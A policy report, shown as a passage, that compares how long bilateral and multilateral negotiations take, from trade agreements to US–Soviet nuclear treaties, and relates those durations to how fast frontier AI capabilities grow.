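# Bilateral and multilateral negotiation speed, and what it means for agreements on frontier AI

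## The question and how to measure the speed of an agreement

Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement between states. Since the 1960s, governments have done this in two main ways. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) negotiated over nuclear missiles and missile defences. Larger groups of states wrote conventions on chemical weapons, landmines and other arms, and let any country join. Many people expect two governments to reach agreement faster than a hundred would.

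A similar problem has now come up with artificial intelligence. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, and some conclude that an agreement to restrain them could be quick because so few would have to agree. Would such a deal come faster than a global convention, and would it come fast enough to matter? Even if the deal took four years and a convention took ten, the companies might build what the deal forbids before it was reached.

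### Who is party to what

A bilateral agreement is between two states. A small-group agreement is among the three to about ten states that matter most to the problem. A multilateral convention is a treaty that many states negotiate and that is usually open to all states, including those that did not help draft it.

Any of these can be a restraint agreement, which limits what its parties may build, train, test or deploy. A promise to share safety research or to meet once a year is not one. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, defines arms control similarly, as a legally binding agreement that limits the production, deployment or use of a weapon and involves some exchange between the parties. It excludes export controls because a government that restricts its own sales has not made an agreement with anyone.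 "Restraint agreement" is slightly broader because it also covers political pledges without legal force.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Today's leading model will soon be ordinary, so negotiators have to choose between limiting whoever is ahead and setting a fixed capability limit for everyone.

A necessary party is an actor whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the agreement. The number of necessary parties can differ from the number of signatories. A convention with 190 members may have depended on five of them, and a treaty between two states may depend on a third that never signed it, or on a company. How many parties are necessary depends on the agreement's purpose. Bennett concludes that backing from larger states is hugely important to nearly every arms control treaty, while smaller states are dispensable for some and essential for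 others. A treaty that works by making a weapon taboo needs support from as many states as possible, while a cap on two arsenals needs only the two states that hold them. An AI agreement could be of either kind, so the small number of leading developers does not by itself determine how many parties are necessary.

### Four clocks

How long a treaty took depends on when you start and stop counting. Bennett splits the making of an arms control treaty into initiation (everything before formal talks), negotiation, and the period after the states adopt a text. Dividing that last period again is useful because a signature, a vote in parliament and a binding obligation can be years apart. This gives four periods to measure: preparation, negotiation, domestic approval, and entry into force.

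Preparation is the hardest stage to put dates on and often the longest. Officials and scientists work out definitions and ways of checking compliance, then wait for political conditions to improve. Bennett reports that this usually takes years and sometimes decades. A short negotiation can therefore follow very long preparation, and applying the negotiating time of an old nuclear treaty to AI assumes that equivalent groundwork exists. Talks may also fail to begin. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, estimates that Washington and Moscow went only about five years without negotiating between 1969 and 1991, but negotiated for only about five years in the three decades after that.

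Negotiating time is the number of months from the first formal session on a text to its signature or adoption. Sokov does not count the Strategic Stability Dialogue, which American and Russian officials held after 2010, as negotiation because they usually met twice a year for a day or two, long enough only to exchange prepared statements. In a negotiation, delegations meet daily for weeks or months. Official US–China meetings on AI likewise count toward negotiating time only once delegations meet to negotiate a text.

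Even so, the starting point can be hard to define. NATO and Warsaw Pact states opened talks on mutual force reductions in the 1970s, reached a deadlock, agreed a new mandate in the 1980s, and finished the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990. The treaty looks quick if the count starts with the new talks, but that leaves out the years of deadlock, in which each side presumably learned a good deal about what the other could not accept.

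Approval at home is the period between signature and ratification, the formal act by which a state commits itself. In the United States, ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some signed treaties never complete this stage. President Carter withdrew SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, from the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and it never came into force.

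Entry into force is the last step, the day the obligations become legally binding between the parties. A bilateral agreement usually enters into force when the two states exchange documents. A multilateral convention normally does so only after a set number of states have ratified it, so the date depends less on one slow parliament than on how quickly the group ratifies.

The measured length of a negotiation depends heavily on which start and end dates are used. START I, a US–Soviet treaty, took about six and a half years from the relaunch of talks in early 1985 to signature, nine years from the first session in June 1982 to signature, and nearly twelve and a half years from that first session to entry into force. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* gives the signature and entry-into-force dates used here.

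This report measures speed in two ways: negotiating time, which covers only the bargaining, and time to force, which is the number of months from the first formal session to the day the agreement legally binds its parties. Both start from a recorded event, whereas preparation has no recorded start. The effect of the number of parties should be clearest in negotiating time. Time to force is closer to what someone worried about AI would want to know, but it can overstate the wait because states may observe an agreement's terms before they are legally bound. After shelving SALT II, for example, the United States announced that it would not undercut the treaty's terms as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

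Both measures count calendar months, including pauses in the talks. Pauses have to count for AI because developers would keep training models during them. The Soviet Union, for example, broke off nuclear talks with the United States in late 1983 and returned in 1985. A historian of bargaining might reasonably subtract that gap.

Negotiating times can mislead in two ways. First, they exist only for talks that produced a text, so an average over signed treaties makes diplomacy look quicker than anyone opening new talks should expect. For example, states have wanted a treaty to end the production of nuclear bomb material for decades, but the average leaves it out because they have never concluded one. Second, a short negotiating time may reflect a weak treaty. Bennett finds that states reach a text far more easily when it has no verification regime of its own, meaning no agreed way to check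 whether the parties comply. An AI pledge that nobody could check might be negotiated quickly and restrain very little.

### Why months matter

Nuclear arsenals in the 1980s changed over years, but AI changes faster. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, provides a rough measure of this speed by tracking the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

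That result uses the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI model has a one-half chance of success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the people needed. A horizon of two hours therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI spends on them. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

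If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it doubles *m*/*d* times during a negotiation of *m* months and ends at 2^(*m*/*d*) times its starting length. When *d* is 3.6, a 12-month negotiation spans about 3.3 doublings, a tenfold increase, and a 30-month negotiation spans about 8.3, an increase of more than 300-fold. The last column below repeats the calculation with a doubling time of seven months, the approximate figure that METR (2026) gives for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

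| Length of negotiation | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in horizon at 3.6 months | Growth in horizon at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 30 months | 8.3 | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| 60 months | 16.7 | 104,000-fold | 380-fold |

If a format shortens talks by 18 months, say from 30 to 12, then at the recent rate five fewer doublings occur during the talks, a factor of 32. The number of parties could therefore matter for AI even if it changed the length of talks by no more than a year or two.

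The table restates lengths of time in terms of a recent trend. It is not a forecast, and the trend may change. The conversion becomes unrealistic for long negotiations. A nine-year negotiation would span 30 doublings, which would take models from tasks of 27 hours today to tasks of three million years.

Another report gives a figure close to the 3.6-month doubling time. In January, a METR (2026) note on the limits of its own method put growth in time horizons at roughly sixfold over the previous nine months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The note also warned that people overstate how precise the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans really take, including in failed attempts. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but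 the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way in a 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over a 30-month negotiation between about 190-fold and 610-fold. The reanalysis did not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that could shift the doubling time itself.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and half an hour. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons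 have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason to treat "tenfold" as a statement about task length and to be wary of translating it into "ten times as capable" or "ten times as dangerous".

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the trend misleads about real work. He compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research tasks, at 80% reliability. The inferred horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and METR itself reports that AI does worse on messier ones. The gap doesn't affect the conversion, because a horizon 33 times shorter that grows at the same rate still grows tenfold in a year. A slower growth rate would affect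 it, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This finding covers only four months at one company, but if it holds up, the seven-month column may be more accurate for practical work, or may even assume growth that is too fast.

The natural standard for the speed of a restraint agreement is whether it binds its parties before they have built what it forbids. The deadline this sets depends on what is forbidden and on forecasts that differ widely. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They published in a hurry and warn of possible errors in the modelling. Their forecasts have also moved much earlier in a short time, as even the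 most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. If they are right, delegations that first met in January 2027 and needed 12 months would sign at the end of that year and still need approval at home. If they needed 30 months, they would sign in the middle of 2029.

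## How the number of parties affects the length of a negotiation

Every government that joins a negotiation brings its own aims, which may conflict with those of any government already taking part. Two parties form one pair, five form ten and 20 form 190, because *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Many of those pairs will have nothing to argue about, so the time needed should grow more slowly than the number of pairs, but delegations still have to find out where the disagreements are.

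Touval (1989), in *Multilateral Negotiation*, explains that bargaining also becomes clumsier with more parties. Two parties can trade concessions directly, but in a larger group a concession that pleases one party may hurt another, and delegations can lose track of who has offered what. In the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of the 1960s, some negotiators did not realise that another country had made them a concession, so they had no reason to give anything back.

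Larger groups must also settle who takes part. Before the 1954 Geneva Conference on Indochina, the United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China but knew that no agreement would work without it. France hesitated to seat Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as full participants, partly because it would then have to give equal standing to the Vietminh, the movement it was fighting. Nine parties eventually attended. These disputes take place before the first formal session, so negotiating time does not include them, which makes large groups look somewhat faster than they are.

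### Vetoes, holdouts and coalitions

Many international talks use a consensus rule, under which any participant can block a decision. In 1975, the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a long negotiation among 35 states over East–West relations, was ready to close, but Romania, Malta and Turkey each withheld consent until the others accepted their proposals. A state that delays an agreement to gain better terms is called a holdout, and each additional state with a veto is another potential holdout.

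*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) calculates how much delay this can cause. In its model, three or more players divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every player declares the smallest share it will accept. Each declaration becomes binding with probability *p*, much as a minister may or may not be able to back out of a public promise. A player chosen at random then proposes a division.

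If everyone must agree, the players can always end up in an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that no player gains by abandoning alone) where they all demand so much that a deal is possible only when at most one demand binds. If each of the *n* players' demands binds independently with probability *p*, the chance of this in any round is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). When *p* is one half, the chance is 50% for three players, 19% for five and 1% for ten. The average wait is then two rounds for three players, about five rounds for five and 93 rounds for ten.

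Requiring all but one of the players to agree, rather than all of them, eliminates the delay. The proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so players compete to demand less. This does not work on a party whose participation is necessary for a restraint agreement, because that party keeps its veto under any voting rule.

States also reduce the number of separate negotiating positions by forming coalitions. More than 150 states took part in the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, but they bargained largely through a few groups. Touval points out, however, that a coalition will be reluctant to reopen a common position it struggled to agree on, as happened with the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, in talks on commodity trade.

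Häge's *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* simulates how long coalitions take to form when states decide by majority vote. The simulation places negotiators at different points on a map of possible policies. With 27 governments, 20 can pass a decision and eight can block one, so each negotiator tries to get into a blocking coalition of eight. In each round, every negotiator not yet in one finds the nearest coalition at least as large as its own and may join it. A negotiator is more likely to join if it is impatient and the coalition's position is close to its own, or if the others are close to outvoting it.

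Häge ran the simulation for groups of six to 30. The number of rounds rose almost linearly with group size, because a larger group needs a larger blocking coalition and negotiators join one at a time. Impatience made the talks much shorter. Dividing the negotiators into two opposed camps made no difference, but little can be inferred from this about two rival powers, because blocking coalitions in the simulation compromise instantly once they have formed, whereas a negotiation between two rivals consists entirely of reaching that compromise.

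Two older arguments concern whether groups cooperate at all, rather than how quickly they reach agreement. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that each member of a large group receives only a small share of the benefit its own effort produces, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify doing all the work itself. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in the 1980s that more players make it harder to gather information, spot cheating and punish it. Governments that expect cheating will probably spend longer negotiating how to check compliance.

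### What 88 trade agreements show

Trade negotiations provide the best measurement of the effect, because there are many of them and they vary in their number of parties. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Negotiations took 28 months on average, counted from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal, which often came weeks or months before signature.

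Comparing the average length of small and large talks would be misleading, because the countries in them may also differ in wealth or in how far apart they are. Moser and Rose therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(Σ*βx*)

The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the rate at which talks still under way at time *t* conclude, roughly the chance that they finish in the next month. The baseline hazard, *h*₀(*t*), can rise or fall as the talks go on, and the model can be fitted without estimating it. Each *x* is a characteristic of the negotiation, such as the average income of the countries, and each *β* is the weight that best fits the data. The exponential turns the weighted sum into a number that multiplies the baseline hazard. A *β* of zero means the characteristic has no effect on the hazard, while a negative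 *β* means that a higher *x* lowers the hazard and so lengthens the talks.

For the number of parties, *x* is the natural logarithm of *n*, and Moser and Rose estimate *β* at −0.642. The multiplier is therefore exp(−0.642 ln *n*), or *n*^−0.642. When a negotiation is compared with an otherwise similar two-party one, the baseline and other shared factors cancel, leaving a hazard ratio of (*n*/2)^−0.642. This is the ratio of their chances of concluding in the next month. For five parties it is 2.5^−0.642, or about 0.56. If two countries had a 5% chance of finishing next month, five otherwise similar countries would have about a 2.8% chance.

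| Parties | Hazard ratio against two parties | 95% range | Average length against two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.70 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.54 | 2.8 times |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 4.4 times |

The ranges are calculated from the standard error of 0.13. The last column also depends on the assumption that the chance of finishing stays the same from month to month, which makes the average length proportional to one divided by the hazard ratio. On that assumption, talks that would take two countries 12 months would take five countries about 22 months and 20 countries about 53. Doubling the number of parties adds about 56% to the length, so the length grows more slowly than the number of parties. That would fit Touval's observation that states simplify large negotiations by grouping together.

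The estimate is fairly stable. When Moser and Rose add other characteristics, such as whether the European Union or the United States took part, the coefficient stays between about −0.50 and −0.78. But it becomes much less precise in some versions, including one that accounts for the involvement of the European Union, the United States and an existing trade bloc.

Negotiating across regions slows an agreement about as much as tripling the number of parties. If the countries come from more than one of the 11 regions that the World Trade Organization (WTO) recognises, the coefficient is −0.687, which halves the hazard. A cross-regional pair such as the United States and China would therefore be expected to take about as long as six otherwise similar countries from one region.

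If two-party talks conclude faster than their small size alone would predict, that would matter for AI. Moser and Rose tested this by adding a separate term for bilateral agreements to their model. Its coefficient is 0.217, with a standard error of 0.60, so it is not statistically significant. The test therefore gives no clear evidence of a special advantage for pairs, but it is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The 95% range runs from 0.4 to 4 times the rate predicted from the number of parties. When they drop the number of parties from the model and keep only the bilateral term, pairs conclude at 2.8 times the rate of larger groups.

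Bilateral negotiations also vary greatly in length. India and Sri Lanka negotiated a trade agreement in 26 days in 1998, while South Korea and Australia took nearly 14 years. The content of the deal probably explains part of this variation. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) studied 198 trade negotiations and found that democracies become slower to agree when a treaty goes well beyond what they have accepted before. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also links more far-reaching provisions to longer talks, but it still advises governments that want a quick deal with one country to seek a bilateral agreement.

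### Why the world trade rounds got longer

People who argue that large negotiations are slow often point to the rounds of talks held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Moser and Rose list the rounds as follows.

| Round | Start | Participants | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
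| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | over 123, unfinished in early 2012 |

The later rounds were both larger and longer, but the first five do not fit that pattern well. The 38 participants at Torquay finished in seven months, while the 26 in the Dillon Round took 22. Sources also disagree about some of the dates. A summary by Moser and Rose on VoxEU reproduces a table in which the Dillon Round lasted only ten months.

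Agendas grew along with membership. The early rounds dealt almost entirely with tariffs. The Tokyo Round took on other barriers to trade, such as subsidies and technical standards, and the Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property. If the coefficient from the regional agreements holds for groups this large, going from 23 participants in the first Geneva round to 123 in the Uruguay Round would multiply the expected length by about 2.9, from six months to about 18. The Uruguay Round took 91 months, so something other than the number of parties, most likely the agenda, must explain much of the difference.

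### Missing talks and missing evidence

In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) examined how long states took to negotiate 168 multilateral agreements, not only on trade, and included the number of parties as one possible influence. Her main finding is about who makes the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organisation made it, security agreements took longer to negotiate and other agreements took less time. Lechner and Wüthrich cite her work for the role of outside organisations and rely on Moser and Rose for the effect of group size. Her study should not be counted as independent confirmation that more parties mean longer talks.

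Moser and Rose's sample includes only signed treaties, so it leaves out failed talks. A Cox model can use data on unfinished talks by recording that they had lasted at least a certain number of months, but the sample included none. If large groups fail more often than pairs, leaving out failed talks makes large groups look faster than they are, and by more than it does for pairs. The Free Trade Area of the Americas, for example, would have joined 34 countries, but the talks missed their 2005 deadline and lapsed.

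The omission can also make bilateral negotiations look faster than they are. South Korea and Australia did not sign their agreement until 2014, so a sample that ends in 2009 leaves out one of the slowest bilateral negotiations on record. The true effect of the number of parties could be larger or smaller than the estimate, though a higher failure rate among large groups seems the more likely problem.

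Data on past negotiating times also leave out talks that never properly began. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. Serious negotiations therefore tend to be about subjects where governments already think they can detect and punish cheating. If nobody knows how to check compliance with an AI agreement, estimates based on past negotiating times will be too optimistic, even for talks between only a few parties.

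### Why two rivals can still be slow

Trade agreements are also an imperfect proxy for arms agreements. Countries usually seek trade agreements with partners whose prosperity helps their own. The parties to an arms agreement may be preparing to fight each other, and each may worry less about its own gains than about whether the other gains more.

Political scientists call a state's worry about gaining less than its rivals a concern for relative gains. Suppose a deal is worth three units to one state and two to another. If they are the only two states that matter, the second falls one unit behind its rival and may refuse. If eight other states of similar importance stay outside the deal, the second state still falls one unit behind its partner but gains two units on each of the eight, so it has more reason to accept. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation most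 between two states and generally matter less as the number of states grows. Mosher (2003) replied in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the conclusion about larger numbers depends on two inaccurate assumptions. This reply concerns the effect of adding states, so it does not make the problem between two rivals any easier.

On trust, Touval adds that one cheat usually does less damage in a large group than between two states, where a single violation can destroy the whole bargain. A cheat in a large group also has to face the displeasure of all the other members. These advantages hold only if no one member is powerful enough to do serious harm alone, which would be hard to assume of an agreement on frontier AI.

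Fearon's main argument explains why even two states that both want an agreement may delay it. In his model, each prefers a different version of the deal, and each waits for the other to give in. State 1 gets *x* per year from its preferred version and *y* from the other, while state 2 gets 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. Until one gives in, they lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ per year. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less they value benefits that come later. If both versions are enforceable and neither side gives in at once, the expected delay is

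(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Suppose the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, both costs are 1, and the discount rate is 5% a year. The expected delay is then about 1.4 years. If the states care less about the future and discount it at 10%, the delay falls to about 0.7 years. If the choice is between 80–20 and 20–80 at the original 5%, the delay rises to five years. A state that values the future more gains more from better terms and minds waiting for them less. It is also more likely to keep an agreement it has signed.

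For AI, the formula has two opposing implications. Governments that expect an agreement to fix the balance of power for decades have a strong reason to hold out. But if both governments see each year without a deal as very dangerous, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are high and the delay shrinks. Raising both from 1 to 3 cuts the five-year delay above to just under two years. A government that believes it is winning the race may put its own cost of delay much lower, and so be willing to wait longer.

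Real negotiations provide some support for Fearon's argument. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Part of this difference may be because states put end dates on simpler deals. If limited duration causes most of it, though, the effect is about as large as the one Moser and Rose's estimate implies for having two parties instead of six. Two governments in a hurry could therefore negotiate a temporary limit on AI development first, though they would have to bargain again before it expired.

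## How long US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties took

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles for five years. They meant to replace the freeze with a fuller treaty, but did not sign one until 20 months after the freeze ended. *From SALT to START*, a chronology by the disarmament campaign group Global Zero, notes that just before the freeze expired, both governments promised to keep to it while they went on talking.

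The replacement, SALT II, is one of eight agreements in the table below. Washington and Moscow negotiated all eight bilaterally, so the number of parties cannot explain why some took much longer than others.

| Agreement | What it did | First formal session | Signed | In force | Negotiating time (months) | Time to force (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Set up an emergency telegraph link | 9 Apr 1963 | 20 Jun 1963 | 20 Jun 1963 | 2 | 2 |
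| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Froze missile launchers and limited missile defences | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 30 | 35 |
| SALT II | Capped long-range missiles and bombers | Nov 1972 | 18 Jun 1979 | Never | 79 | – |
| INF | Abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | 72 | 78 |
| START I | Cut each side to 6,000 long-range warheads | 29 Jun 1982 | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 109 | 149 |
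| START II | Would have cut each side to 3,000–3,500 | Jun 1992 | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | about 7 | – |
| Moscow Treaty | Cut each side to 1,700–2,200 | Jan 2002 | 24 May 2002 | 1 Jun 2003 | about 4 | about 16 |
| New START | Cut each side to 1,550 | May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 11 | 21 |

Some of these durations depend on which opening date is used. The hotline took about half a year counting from December 1962, when the United States proposed it in a working paper. But *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) dates Soviet acceptance to 5 April 1963, and the two delegations first met to negotiate the link four days later. For START I, the nonprofit NTI gives May 1982, whereas the official announcement, held by the Reagan Library (1982), set the first session for 29 June. START II and the Moscow Treaty have no clear opening day because ministers and senior officials worked out much of the content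 in a series of meetings. START II took 11 months instead of seven if counted from January 1992, when Presidents Bush and Yeltsin each proposed deeper cuts.

The median negotiating time for all eight agreements is about 20 months. Without the hotline and the Moscow Treaty, it is 51 months. The second figure is the better guide to a restraint agreement on AI, because the hotline did not limit any weapons and the Moscow Treaty had no verification measures of its own. METR found that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 14 times in 51 months, and three times in the 11 months that New START took.

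Neither median is precise. None of the eight took between 11 and 30 months, and the first median falls in that gap, so adding or removing one case would change it a lot. The list also leaves out narrower deals, such as a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which the two governments negotiated in weeks but did not bring into force until 1990.

Knowing only that a negotiation has two parties gives very little idea of how long it will take. START I took ten times as long as New START, while Moser and Rose's estimate for trade talks implies that 20 countries take only about 4.4 times as long as two. The comparison is loose because it sets two extreme cases against an average effect.

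### What made some of them quick

Three of the four quickest agreements drew on START I. START II added deeper cuts to it, and New START replaced it. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own because the two governments could rely on those in START I. NTI describes START I as probably the longest treaty in history, with separate protocols such as those on inspections and the destruction of missiles. Once that text existed, later negotiators could concentrate on new numerical limits and a few other changes.

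One of those changes concerned how to count warheads. START I counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had been tested with, which was ten for the Soviet SS-18. Under New START, inspectors checked how many warheads a missile actually carried. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START and had also worked on START I, explains this change in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. START I and the three agreements that drew on it took about 131 months to negotiate in total, of which START I took 109. Governments have no similar text to draw on for AI, so negotiating a first agreement with serious verification would probably be more like negotiating START I than New START.

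Simple obligations also helped. The hotline *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) runs to a few pages, mostly about the cable's route, the supply of teleprinters and who would pay for which stretch of line. American officials kept the talks simple too, by keeping them bilateral. According to a news report from the opening day, New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*, Britain hinted that it wanted to take part, and the Americans worried that France and others would then ask for the same.

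Negotiators in the slow talks spent most of their time on what the agreement should cover. In SALT I, the Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defences first and leave offensive missiles for later, and the United States refused. They also disagreed about which weapons were "strategic". The Soviet Union wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which would have brought in American bombers based in Europe but left out Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, exchanges between the two leaderships broke the deadlock over missile defences in May 1971, 18 months into the talks. The leaders signed 12 months later.

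The INF talks followed a similar course but took longer. When they resumed in 1985 after the Soviet walkout, the two governments tied them to negotiations on long-range weapons and missile defence, so a dispute over one could hold up the others. The U.S. Department of Defense dates the Soviet offer of a separate INF deal to 28 February 1987, more than five years after the first session. The United States presented a draft treaty four days later, and both leaders signed in December. In both SALT I and INF, delegations needed a year or less once their leaders had settled the scope.

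AI negotiators would face a similar problem. They would have to decide whether to limit the training of models, their military use or the chips that run them, and each government would prefer to first limit whatever its rival does better.

Leaders wanted agreements for different reasons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Afterwards, leaders urgently wanted a direct link, which diplomats had discussed without success since 1958. The crisis also pushed them towards the 1963 test ban. For the INF treaty, Gottemoeller credits the new American missiles in Western Europe, which could have hit command posts in Moscow without warning. In terms of Fearon's model, the missiles made each year without a deal worse for the Soviet Union.

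Better relations may matter as much as any of these factors. Three of the four quickest agreements came after the Soviet Union collapsed, and eight cases are too few to separate the effect of better relations from the effect of reusing text from an earlier treaty.

Both sides kept expanding their nuclear arsenals during the slow talks. According to FAS, Soviet land-based long-range missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years, while the United States fitted more of its missiles with multiple warheads. The 1972 freeze included launchers already operational or under construction. A government that expects a freeze at current levels has a reason to build quickly while it negotiates, and a company or government that expects a cap on AI training could reason the same way.

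The table does not include preparation, which took even longer. The United States first proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964, nearly six years before the first SALT session. By July 1968 the two governments had agreed to start talks, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the next month, which delayed the opening until November 1969.

### Approval at home

A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate, so 34 opponents in a full chamber can block one that the president has already signed. This makes the Senate something like a third party to the negotiation, and senators do not have to reveal their terms until the two governments have finished negotiating.

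Senate approval can be quick. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and the treaty entered into force less than six months after it was signed. The Moscow Treaty took a year from signature to entry into force. New START took ten months, almost as long as its negotiation. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, six votes more than it needed.

Gottemoeller recalls that President Carter was already having difficulty winning Senate support for SALT II before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Critics feared that the Soviet Union could load many more warheads onto its heavy missiles and upset the nuclear balance.

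Delay can also come from the Russian side. The Senate approved START II in January 1996, three years after it was signed, and the Russian parliament took until April 2000. Russia attached conditions connected with the ABM Treaty, and the United States never met them. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty and Russia abandoned START II, nine and a half years after the two presidents had signed it.

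START I was delayed because the number of necessary parties rose from two to five. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing the treaty, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* explains that Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan then had to join the United States in a new protocol, which they signed in May 1992. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, 40 months after the original signature.

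The agreements took much longer when approval time is included. If the two that never entered into force are counted as taking longer than all the others, the median time to entry into force is about four years and eight months for the full list. It rises to nine and a half years without the hotline agreement and the Moscow Treaty.

### Avoiding the Senate vote

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally but is not a treaty in the constitutional sense. The hotline agreement was one, and it entered into force the day delegates signed it. The 1972 freeze was also an executive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, but the ABM Treaty, signed the same day, went to the Senate.

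Congress still had to approve the freeze. A 1961 law bars the government from agreeing to limit its armed forces or armaments unless it uses the treaty procedure or Congress authorises the limit by legislation. President Nixon therefore asked both houses for approval, which required only a simple majority in each. It is unclear whether the same law would cover a limit on commercial AI models, since these are not weapons in the ordinary sense. If the president lacked the power to make companies comply, the government would need new legislation anyway.

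Negotiators made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political commitment with no binding force in international law, so it needed no Senate vote. The United States left the deal in 2018 under a new president.

Both routes are faster but give less assurance that the promise will last. A treaty endorsed by two-thirds of the Senate has support from both parties, which a foreign government may reasonably see as evidence that the next president will keep it. An agreement that rests on one president's authority offers less such evidence, so the other side may ask for more up front or hold back concessions that it could not reverse. But Senate approval is no guarantee either. Presidents withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, though each had been in force for about 30 years by then. For a short-term limit on AI, durability might matter less than getting the limit in place.

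### What the ratification gap shows

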